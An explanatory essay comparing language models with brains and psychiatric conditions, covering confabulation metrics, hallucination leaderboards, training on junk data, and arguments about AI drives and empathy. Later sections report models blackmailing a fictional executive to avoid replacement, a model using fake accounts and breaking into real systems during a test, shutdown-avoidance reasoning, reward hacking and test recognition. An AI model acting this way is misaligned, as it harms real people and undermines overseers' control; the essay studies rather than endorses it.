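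Psychiatric researchers de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues point out in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026) that a hallucination is a false perception, such as hearing a voice in a silent room, while a model that only processes text perceives nothing. They prefer "confabulation", as when a person with dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, fills a memory gap with an invented event, believes it, and recounts it without intending to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch, the doctors who compared models to an unchecked left hemisphere, chose the same word, which also covers the reasons that split-brain patients invent for their own actions.

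"Hallucination" fits speech recognition somewhat better. OpenAI's Whisper, which transcribes speech, sometimes inserts words that nobody said, especially when the recording contains silence or noise. De Boer and colleagues cite a finding that 38% of these insertions contained violent, sexual or stereotyping content. The voices that patients hear are often threatening too, but Whisper's insertions come from patterns in its training data, not from fear.

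### Measuring confabulation

Farquhar and colleagues defined "confabulation" more narrowly, so that researchers could measure it. They use it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers a program uses to pick tokens. When they asked a model what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. A model that repeats a popular misconception every time has instead learned the error from its training text, so it needs a different remedy. Farquhar and colleagues think it is unhelpful to call both kinds of error hallucinations.

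Their method asks a model the same question ten times and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. The simplest version then calculates the "semantic entropy":

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" all mean the same thing, so ten such answers form one group and *H* is 0. If six answers out of ten name G12C and four name G12D, *H* is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. Ten answers with ten different meanings give an *H* of about 2.30. Comparing wording instead of meaning would give the answers about Paris a high entropy, even though they all agree.

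The team tested this on 30 combinations of question sets and open models such as Llama 2. For a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one right answer, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Entropy based on wording scored 69%, and a method that used the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true scored 70%. This last result shows that, unlike the patients, who believe their stories, these models had some information that their answers were doubtful.

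The method can group answers wrongly. One model always gave 1998 as the launch year of a television service but sometimes added the day, so the method treated the two versions as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. A more serious limit is that the method misses consistent errors, because their entropy is zero. Developers can also make any model consistent by lowering its "temperature", a setting that controls how often it picks less probable tokens, and the model would then invent the same fact every time.

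This definition does not match the clinical one, because a patient who told the same false story every day would still be confabulating. The measurement works just as well without the comparison to patients.

### Whether invention is built in

Many people have concluded that language models will always invent things, because they produce probable text and have no built-in way of checking it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) supports part of this view by showing mathematically that a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, extends the argument but concludes that falsehoods are inevitable only for base models, which have had just the first stage of training.

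The paper uses birthdays as its main example because they can't be worked out from a pattern. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. Alan Turing found that the share of items seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So if 20% of the birthdays in a training text appear exactly once, about a fifth of birthday questions should concern people whose birthdays are not in the text. For those people, a base model has learned only that the answer is a date, so it spreads its probability over the calendar, and the date it produces is almost certainly wrong.

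The general result connects writing with judging:

error rate in writing ≳ 2 × error rate in telling true statements from false ones

A model is "calibrated" if its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true, and training to predict text tends to produce calibration. If a calibrated model used as a judge would misclassify 10% of an even mixture of true and false statements, at least about 20% of what it writes should be false.

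The proof applies to any system that learns to match the statistics of a text, whether or not it is a transformer or produces one token at a time. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything, and a network could in principle do the same. The theorem therefore does not support the idea that the architecture causes these errors.

Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, and it does reduce some falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues think others persist because of how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, so guessing is always the better strategy. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit.

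"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question should state how confident a model has to be before it answers. If that threshold is *t*, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and declining to answer scores zero. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points. A model that is 80% sure should then decline, because its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, while one that is 95% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.5. The paper compares the model to a student who bluffs in an exam. This comparison is more useful than the one with a patient, because it suggests changing the marking scheme.

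### How often models guess in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes a "hallucination rate" based on difficult factual questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define it as

rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + refusals to answer)

The model has instructions to answer only if it is confident. The first row below comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the others from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), both by Artificial Analysis.

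| Model | Reported | Hallucination rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 59% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28 October | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | 11% | 58% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 28 October | 4% | 48% | about 2% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the published ones. For example, the test's overall score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, and Opus 5.5 scored 48.

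If the architecture fixed the rate, it should not vary this much. The rate can also change quickly at one company. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra gave wrong answers to 51% of the questions it could not answer correctly, down from 92% for OpenAI's previous model. The companies don't publish their full designs, so differences in architecture may contribute, but Kalai's explanation fits the figures well. No model in the table has reached zero, and it is safe to make the weaker prediction that any system that attempts hard questions will sometimes be wrong, as people are.

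GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% rate leaves out every question the model got right, including lucky guesses, so it is not the share of all its answers that are false. A model can also lower its rate by declining to answer. On an earlier version of the test, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model too small to store many facts.

The test asks for short answers such as names, dates and numbers, and the model has no web search or other tools. It therefore does not measure invented details in a long report or how often a model catches its mistakes by looking things up. An AI system wrote the questions and another model grades the answers. Each question counts once, so the rate does not separate confabulation in Farquhar's sense from errors that a model makes every time. Other tests give very different numbers. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's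 evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first put the model's hallucination rate at 4.2% and, a few hours later, at 2%.

Leaderboards have begun to change in the way Kalai's team wanted. Since October, Artificial Analysis (2026) has based 10% of its main index on accuracy in this test and 5% on not guessing wrongly. If points are proportional to each score, a model that answers half the questions correctly and declines the rest earns 10 of those 15 points. If it instead guesses at the rest and gets a fifth of them right, it earns 6.

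### A dementia test for chatbots

Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz (2024) gave five chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, which doctors use to look for early dementia. Their paper, *Age against the machine*, appeared in the Christmas issue of the BMJ, a medical journal that prints light-hearted research every Christmas. A score below 26 out of 30 suggests mild cognitive impairment. ChatGPT 4o scored 26, ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each scored 25, Gemini 1.5 scored 22 and Gemini 1.0 scored 16. The researchers concluded that "older" chatbots, like older patients, tend to do worse.

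The paper contains obvious jokes. The chatbots have no hands, so they typed "tap" for the letter A. Gemini 1.5 drew a clock shaped like an avocado, which the neurologists linked to dementia. No chatbot expressed concern about a boy who is about to fall in a standard test picture, and the neurologists compared this to the lack of empathy in another form of dementia. They wrote that they used all such terms "solely as a metaphor".

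Some readers took the joke literally. HealthDay's *Chatbot "Brains" May Slow with Age* (2024) reported that AI programs show signs of impairment "as they grow older", and *Age against the machine*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, found several other news outlets that seemed to have missed it. A reader's comment under that post identifies the error as confusing impairment, which is a condition, with decline, which is a process. "Older" in the study means released earlier, and Gemini 1.0 did worse than Gemini 1.5 because it was weaker from the start. To find decline, the researchers would have had to test the same model twice, and a model whose weights stay fixed should do about as well the second time.

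The diagnosis of impairment is also questionable because the cut-off of 26 comes from experience with people, for whom a lost point suggests a lost ability. ChatGPT 4 and Claude each scored 25, losing two points because they did not say where they were and the rest on drawing tasks. With those two points, both would have passed with 27.

The scores were real, and they showed that chatbots of the time were poor at drawing clocks and joining numbered dots. *DiAbot*, a paper on a dementia-screening program, cites them in earnest as evidence of this weakness, which is fair if readers remember that the models date from 2023 and 2024.

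### Brain rot

Further training on bad material can make a model worse. "Brain rot" is a popular term for what endless trivial posts supposedly do to people. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether something similar happens to language models. They continued training four small models, with half a billion to 8 billion weights, on posts from Twitter. One definition of junk was short posts with more than 500 likes, replies and shares. A control group of models trained on the same amount of text from long posts with no such reactions. All the models then received the same brief training in following instructions. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. Lower is better in the last two rows.

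| | No posts | Long, unpopular posts | Short, popular posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with written reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Risk score on harmful requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| "Psychopathy" in a personality test | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |

Training on popular posts clearly did more damage than training on unpopular ones. But the personality result is less striking than it sounds, because about half of the increase in "psychopathy" also appeared in the model trained on long posts that nobody had liked.

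The damage came from training, which makes a model imitate its text. The name suggests that models deteriorate by reading rubbish, as people supposedly do when they scroll, but a chatbot with fixed weights can summarise posts all day without changing. The main symptom fits imitation, since the model often answered without writing out any reasoning after it was trained on short posts. Length was not the only cause. Choosing posts by length alone lowered the science score by 10.0 points relative to the control, and choosing them by popularity alone lowered it by 16.6. The models never saw the number of likes, so popular posts must differ in some other way that the study does not identify.

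The share of short, popular posts in the mixture also matters. When they made up a fifth of it, the science score was 71.2, hardly below the control's 72.1. The team also tried a second definition, in which GPT-4o-mini picked out sensational or superficial posts. Training only on those lowered the score from 76.6 to 67.7, but there was no loss when better posts made up 20% of the mixture.

The damaged model still scored 17.3 points below the original on the science questions after training on 50,000 instruction examples, which contained nearly five times as many tokens as the junk data. Xing and colleagues take this as a sign of lasting damage, though other training data might work better. They now call their work a pilot study and limit its conclusions to Twitter posts and the models they tested.

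### Lobotomy

In a lobotomy, an operation common in the 1940s, surgeons cut connections in the front of the brain, which left many patients apathetic. Users say that a company has "lobotomized" a chatbot when the chatbot becomes blander or refuses more requests, and they usually blame safety training. In February 2023, many said this of Microsoft's Bing Chat after the company limited conversations to five questions, a restriction that changes nothing inside the network.

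Safety training changes a model's weights, usually as part of broader training on human preferences, and developers have measured how that training affects other abilities. OpenAI reported in 2022 that it lowered GPT-3's scores on some tests of translation and reading comprehension, and that mixing in ordinary text greatly reduced the drop. Researchers at Anthropic found the same year that it made small models worse at standard tests but larger ones slightly better. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before the training and 74.0% after it.

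GPT-4's probabilities also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's graphs comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The two matched closely before the later training and clearly less well afterwards, though the model could still answer the questions. These measurements cover preference training as a whole, and the models are from 2022 and 2023, so the results do not show what a model loses through safety training in late 2026.

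Refusing a harmless question leaves the user without help, but the model may still be able to answer it. Xing and colleagues cite several studies in which specially written prompts or a little further training undid safety training. Surgeons cannot undo a lobotomy so easily, so the label can mislead both people who worry about safety and people who complain about refusals. Someone who believes that developers have removed a model's dangerous knowledge will trust the safeguards too much.

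### The psychiatrists' defence

De Boer and colleagues defend clinical comparisons within limits. They write that human and machine confabulation are alike mainly in "observable behaviour", such as filling gaps and keeping a story coherent, and that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. A model has no memories of its own life to lose. They also expect the parallels to change as models change.

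Within these limits, the comparison can suggest when errors are likely. Witnesses who hear that two cars "smashed" into each other may remember broken glass that was never there. Similarly, a prompt such as "Explain why vaccines cause autism" can lead a model to accept a false premise. Both people and models may answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although Noah built it. This parallel holds better for some models than for others. In Hagendorff and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT-4 noticed such false assumptions far more often than people did.

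De Boer's team also connect psychiatric treatments with engineering methods. Therapists teach patients to ask whether a perception makes sense and whether other people share it, and developers can have a model check its own answer or compare it with another model's. This resemblance doesn't show that psychiatry led to the engineering methods. Farquhar's team, for instance, derived semantic entropy from statistics.

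The psychiatrists' defence is less convincing about causes than about behaviour. They suggest that brains and models make similar errors because both draw inferences under uncertainty, but this explanation is so broad that it also applies to weather forecasting. Their restriction to observable behaviour is more useful. It would have prevented the headlines about ageing chatbots, since nobody had observed a chatbot get worse over time.

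## Arguments about danger from missing drives and missing empathy

People compare models with patients to describe how models go wrong by accident. They also use comparisons with the brain to predict whether an AI system would act against its users on purpose. Some find it reassuring that AI has no evolved urge to survive or dominate, while others worry that it has no feeling for the people it might harm.

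### No instinct for power

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue against the fear that intelligent machines will seize power. They think people expect this because clever primates used their intelligence to gain rank. In their view, intelligence only helps an animal reach its goals, and the goals themselves, including survival, came from natural selection. Because AI systems did not evolve, Zador and LeCun conclude that their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

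Zador and LeCun use evidence from other animals to suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance. Orangutans are also very intelligent, but they live mostly alone and the females don't seek dominance. Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* similarly argues that fear of AI confuses intelligence with a will to power.

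The elephants are reasonable evidence that intelligence alone doesn't create a wish to dominate. But the argument shows only that machines lack one cause of power-seeking, and there may be others.

### Reasons to avoid being switched off

Planning is another possible cause. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running and to gain resources, because both help it reach the goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this "instrumental convergence". In a public exchange on Facebook in 2019, Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, made the point to LeCun and Zador with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them even if it doesn't fear death.

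Suppose the robot earns 1 point for delivering the coffee, and there is a probability *q* that someone will switch it off first. Its expected score is 1 − *q* if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − *c* if it disables the switch at a penalty of *c* points. It therefore disables the switch whenever *c* is smaller than *q*. With a 10% chance of being switched off and no penalty, disabling the switch raises its expected score from 0.9 to 1.

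LeCun replied that only very careless engineers would give a powerful machine such a crude goal without safeguards. A penalty of 0.2 would be enough to protect the switch in this example. But if the job takes 100 days and the machine has a 1% chance of being switched off each day, *q* rises to 63%, and the same penalty is too small. Engineers would have to get the penalty right for every job the machine might take on.

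The calculation also assumes that the robot knows about the switch, plans ahead and cares only about the result. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes (2025) calls preferences about how the world ends up "consequentialist". He thinks a very capable AI will need some of them, because people and machines accomplish ambitious things mainly by wanting them to happen. But he thinks it could also care about how it acts along the way, just as a person can sincerely want to be a good friend. A robot that wanted to leave its operators in control while it worked would have no reason to touch the switch.

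Byrnes lists three reasons to expect machines that care only about results: such machines might outcompete others, concern for results might crowd out a machine's other preferences, or training might select for caring only about results. He thinks each has some force but takes the last most seriously, because a reward for good behaviour can't distinguish a machine that avoids doing wrong from one that avoids getting caught.

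Russell's example shows that a machine can resist being switched off without having a survival instinct. Whether a particular machine will resist depends on what its training has led it to pursue.

### The comparison with psychopathy

*Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, 2023), co-written by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, argues that current approaches to artificial empathy, which teach machines to recognise emotions and respond suitably but leave out feeling, "promote sociopathic behaviors". An article from USC Dornsife, part of the University of Southern California, goes further and describes AI agents as sociopathic by nature. It adds that human sociopaths are at least restrained by fear of the consequences for themselves, while AI has no such fear.

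The comparison depends on the distinction between cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone else thinks or feels, and affective empathy, which is being moved by it. A nurse shows cognitive empathy when she infers from a patient's wince that he is in pain, and affective empathy when his pain distresses her.

Psychologists have found that people can understand what others think without caring much about their distress, and the reverse. In a 2010 study by Alice Jones and colleagues, boys with psychopathic tendencies could work out what other people were thinking but cared less about others' distress. Boys with autism showed roughly the opposite pattern. In 1997, James Blair and colleagues showed pictures to 18 psychopathic prisoners and 18 other prisoners and measured how much they sweated. The psychopathic prisoners reacted less than the others to pictures of people in distress,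 but about as much as the others to threatening pictures.

Psychopathic offenders may be able to respond to other people's feelings but not do so spontaneously. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men as they watched videos of hands touching, for example in a caress or a slap. At first, the offenders' brains responded less in areas that are also active when people experience such interactions themselves. When the researchers told them to try to feel what the people in the videos felt, most of the difference disappeared.

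Language models have something like cognitive empathy, since the best ones can often work out what a speaker means or believes. They have none of the bodily reactions that Blair measured, though nobody knows how to test whether they feel anything. This likeness to psychopathy is real, but it covers only a small part of the condition. A callous lack of empathy is one of 20 items on the checklist that clinicians commonly use, and others include impulsiveness, proneness to boredom and living off other people.

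Those other traits matter because a lack of feeling doesn't give anyone a reason to do harm. A psychopathic fraudster acts because he wants money, and he lacks the concern for his victims that might have stopped him. Empathy also predicts aggression poorly. A 2014 meta-analysis by David Vachon and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.11, so differences in empathy accounted for roughly 1% of the differences in aggression.

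The psychopathy argument has the same weakness as Zador and LeCun's, because the absence of one cause doesn't show that the effect is absent. Affective empathy makes people kind, but a machine might behave kindly for other reasons, such as having learned from text in which people comfort each other.

The two arguments also support opposite designs. Christov-Moore and colleagues want engineers to build "artificially vulnerable" AI, with something of its own at stake, as a basis for real empathy. Zador and LeCun find machines reassuring because they have no such stake. A machine that valued its own survival might come to understand harm better, but it would also have a direct reason to resist being switched off. Anyone building one would first need evidence that its concern for itself would extend to people, since humans' concern for themselves often doesn't extend to others.

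### Byrnes's two-part brain

Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on AI safety, has a more detailed theory of where drives and kindness come from. In a 2022 series of essays, he divided the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The learning part, which includes the cortex and makes up about 96% of the brain, starts out knowing nothing useful and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits that make food rewarding to a hungry person and pain unpleasant. He thinks that in most people it also makes kindness and fitting in rewarding.

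An experiment that Byrnes has discussed at length shows why the division is attractive. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that when a certain lever appeared, they would get a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats learned to turn away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made them crave salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats went up to it and nibbled it, though they had not yet tasted salt in this new state. The craving had changed the lever's value to them without changing what they had learned about it.

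This supports separating what an animal knows from what it wants, but it doesn't show that the learning part starts out blank. Genes lay out much of the cortex's organisation before birth. Byrnes's conclusion about AI depends only on the weaker claim that learning about people doesn't by itself make anyone care about them. In his example, an observer with no social instincts sees a man queue for ice cream. The observer learns that queuing gets you ice cream, but has no urge to join in or follow the rules.

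Language models avoid this problem in a way that brains can't. A person can predict the next word in a conversation without any urge to say it, but a model in its first stage of training learns to write whatever word comes next in the text. Byrnes calls this a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior". Kind people usually stay kind when circumstances change, so a model that imitates them will mostly do so too. He therefore thinks it was reasonable to trust the apparent kindness of earlier language models.

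His 2025 essay explains why he expects this to change. Suppose that after the first stage of training, 60% of a model's possible behaviour is kind and stays kind, 2% looks kind but turns harmful when an opportunity arises, and 38% is rude or incoherent. Training on human preferences removes most of the last group. It can't tell the first two apart, so they keep their ratio of 30 to 1. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then rewards whatever succeeds, including cheating, and Byrnes expects this to favour the harmful kind. (The percentages are only an illustration, and his own version is a rough sketch without data.)

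He still thought in 2025 that models got nearly all their ability from imitation. In a made-up example, a model's chance of writing a difficult proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after the first stage, imitation, 1% after training on preferences and 30% after reinforcement learning. Imitation accounts for 47 of the 49.5 powers of ten in that increase. But even if those numbers were right, a small amount of later training could still determine which available behaviours a model uses.

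Byrnes is much more worried about "brain-like" AI, a future kind that would learn everything through reward, as he thinks brains do. It would have no imitation stage, so without the right reward it would treat people as just another mechanism to exploit. He thinks the human genome makes people compassionate with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, but nobody knows what that code is.

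Some critics doubt that engineers will discover such a system soon, since neuroscientists have studied the brain for so long without finding its central algorithm. Others reply that many designs could come after language models, and that a truly brain-like one could be made kind in the way people are. Byrnes agrees in principle that it could be made kind, and is trying to work out what reward that would take. He had also thought reinforcement learning was unlikely to carry language models past what people know, and critics asked why it couldn't. The proofs of 2026 suggest that the critics were right. This is uncomfortable for them, though, because Byrnes had said that people should worry more about language models if reinforcement learning came to matter more.

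### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several companies. In the main experiment, the model managed email for a fictional firm and was told to promote American competitiveness. It learned from the emails that the firm was changing direction, that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to replace the model at five o'clock that day, and that he was having an affair. The table shows how often some of the models tried to blackmail him.

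| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| o3 (adapted version) | 9% |
| o4-mini (adapted version) | 1% |

The researchers adapted the scenario for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini because these models often misunderstood the original. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the blackmail stopped. Telling the models not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail but did not end it.

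This counts against the reassuring argument, since the models acted to preserve themselves without having evolved. But planning towards a goal doesn't fully explain the behaviour either. In an earlier version of the scenario, which Anthropic had reported on that May, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values and was more capable. A system acting only to achieve its goal should have favoured such a replacement. Imitation is a plausible explanation, because the training text contains many stories in which threatened people fight back, as well as stories from films like *The Terminator* in which threatened machines do the same.

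The blackmail rates don't clearly support Byrnes's worry about reinforcement learning. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which had a lot of it, rarely blackmailed, while GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, usually did. But the companies' safety training also differed, and two of these models faced a different version of the scenario. A better test would compare copies of one model that differ only in how much reinforcement learning they have had.

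Many people objected that the scenario was contrived. The useful facts appeared close together in a small set of emails, and the more acceptable ways of avoiding replacement were unlikely to work. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged this, and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. They thought both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes and too readily attributed human traits to their subjects.

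The models may also have treated the scenario as fiction. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that it was only playing along with an obvious story, though what it wrote may not be what determined its behaviour.

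The objection is a good reason not to use the 96% as an estimate of how often models blackmail people, but it is weaker against the finding that they sometimes will, because real companies also have secrets in their email. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), treated the study as an exception to his view that most current models are "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones.

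### Harm to real people during tests

By 2026 there was evidence from outside fictional companies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the model's internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

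The model used harmful means to pursue an ordinary goal that people had set. Nobody had told it that its survival was at stake. This resembles the behavior of Russell's coffee robot more than a lust for power. It also shows a gap in Zador and LeCun's reassurance, because a machine can harm people while pursuing the goal we set.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which motives are harder to read. Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. The break-in alone doesn't show whether a model believed it was doing an exercise or realised that the instructions were false and carried on, which would be much worse. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company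 told Congress in a letter that such incidents were best explained by the faulty setup "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked the letter back.

Researchers can narrow down a model's possible motives by changing one circumstance at a time. If a model stops breaking into a target once it has clear evidence that the target is real, its earlier behaviour probably depended on a false belief that it wasn't. If the model continues, that belief doesn't explain the behaviour. Such experiments can identify a motive in the limited sense of what the behaviour depends on, but they can't show whether the model feels fear or ambition. A model could blackmail someone consistently without feeling anything. Its written reasoning can suggest a motive to test, but may leave out what influenced its behaviour.

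Better behaviour is just as ambiguous. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models did better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about why. The models may have been trained better or may have recognised that they were being tested. Researchers need tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary work to tell which explanation is right, and such tests become harder to build as models improve.

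METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, avoids some of these problems by rating incidents on how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what the user intended. Neither scale requires a view about feelings, but deciding whether an agent acted knowingly still requires judging what information it had and used.

### METR's review of the current risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. It claimed, among other things, that the models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely. It acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed.

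In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training that had made the models well-behaved. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did not.

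Unlike the brain analogies, this reassurance doesn't depend on what a model wants or feels, because a system that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect whatever its motives. But it holds only while models' abilities remain limited, and developers are working to remove those limits. Jurkovic and colleagues judged models as of July 2026, so their conclusion doesn't automatically apply to more capable ones.

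## How to judge a brain analogy

The arguments from missing drives and missing empathy both had a gap between the comparison and the conclusion, as do many others about models and brains. Six steps help to find such gaps:

1. Write out the mapping item by item, including the differences.
2. Check that the claim about the brain is true.
3. Decide whether the likeness is in behaviour, algorithm or physical mechanism.
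4. Derive a prediction that could fail.
5. Compare the result with a baseline, such as an untrained network or a different diagnosis.
6. Restate the conclusion without brain words and see whether it still follows.

This is only a checklist, since Norton was probably right to doubt that a general formula exists. Even the usual guidelines can conflict, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In 1785, for example, Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because they also orbit the sun and turn on an axis. One later philosopher found this plausible because the conclusion was modest, while John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew little about the planets.

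### Relations and surface features

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner argued that an analogy carries over relations between things and mostly ignores their individual properties. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. The fact that both are often cylindrical is irrelevant. When people compare an atom with the solar system, they carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than the planets, but not that it is hotter, because only mass belongs to the same system of relations as attraction and orbits.

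Writing out the mapping is useful because people tend to remember cases that look alike. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment in which people needed a persuasive comparison for a situation that was analogous to a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when it didn't. A chatbot's fluent nonsense may likewise remind people of Wernicke's aphasia before they have asked what causes either.

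Matching relations can mislead too. After scientists found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, one could argue by analogy that Mars has simple life. Mars today is frozen, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago does. But cold makes life harder, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars.

The philosopher Paul Bartha, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on analogy, therefore starts with the source, where an argument needs a clear link between the shared features and the conclusion. There must also be no known reason why the link would fail in the target. For instance, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter, which suggests that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area. To judge this, a mathematician would look at what the proof for rectangles uses and check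 whether boxes have it too. Hesse required the link to be causal, but Bartha also accepts other kinds, such as a proof.

Bartha's requirement explains why the claim about the brain needs checking before anyone looks at a model. If the link doesn't exist in brains, it can't be carried over to the model. An argument that starts from logical "left-brained" people fails this check. Its conclusion about the model may still be true, but it needs other support.

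### Behaviour, algorithm and mechanism

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system. The computational level is the problem it solves, the algorithmic level is the steps it follows, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry them out. A pocket calculator and a person with a pencil solve the same problem when they add two numbers, but the steps and the physical parts differ.

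In *Foundation models are not the brain* (2025), Trappenberg applies these levels to AI. He lists physical differences, such as the brain's many feedback connections, and notes that someone could dismiss them as mere implementation. He replies that behaviour differs too, citing puzzles in which people generalise from a few examples but models had difficulty. Unlike a model's lack of living cells, a difference in behaviour may disappear with the next model, so any report of one needs a date.

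The level of an analogy matters because similarity at one level doesn't guarantee similarity at another. *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) gives the example of two clocks that look identical and show the same time, though one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. Opening one doesn't show how the other works, and we can't conclude that the digital clock needs winding because the clockwork one does. Similar behaviour isn't enough to predict that a model will break down the way a brain does, because how a system breaks down depends on how it works.

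### Predictions and baselines

Guest and Martin also argue that, in studies comparing networks with brains, a correlation with human data doesn't show that a model does what people do. If a model works as people do, its results should correlate with theirs, but researchers often write as if the reverse were also true. This affirms the consequent, like concluding from a wet street that it has rained when someone may have washed it. Guest and Martin add that researchers draw conclusions about a network's likeness to the brain only from its successes. When tiny changes to a photograph make a network mistake a panda for a gibbon, researchers usually decide that the network needs adjusting rather than that it was never like a brain.

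A correlation can still be evidence, and Bayes's rule gives its strength:

odds after the test = odds before × P(match if the mechanism is the same) / P(match if it is different)

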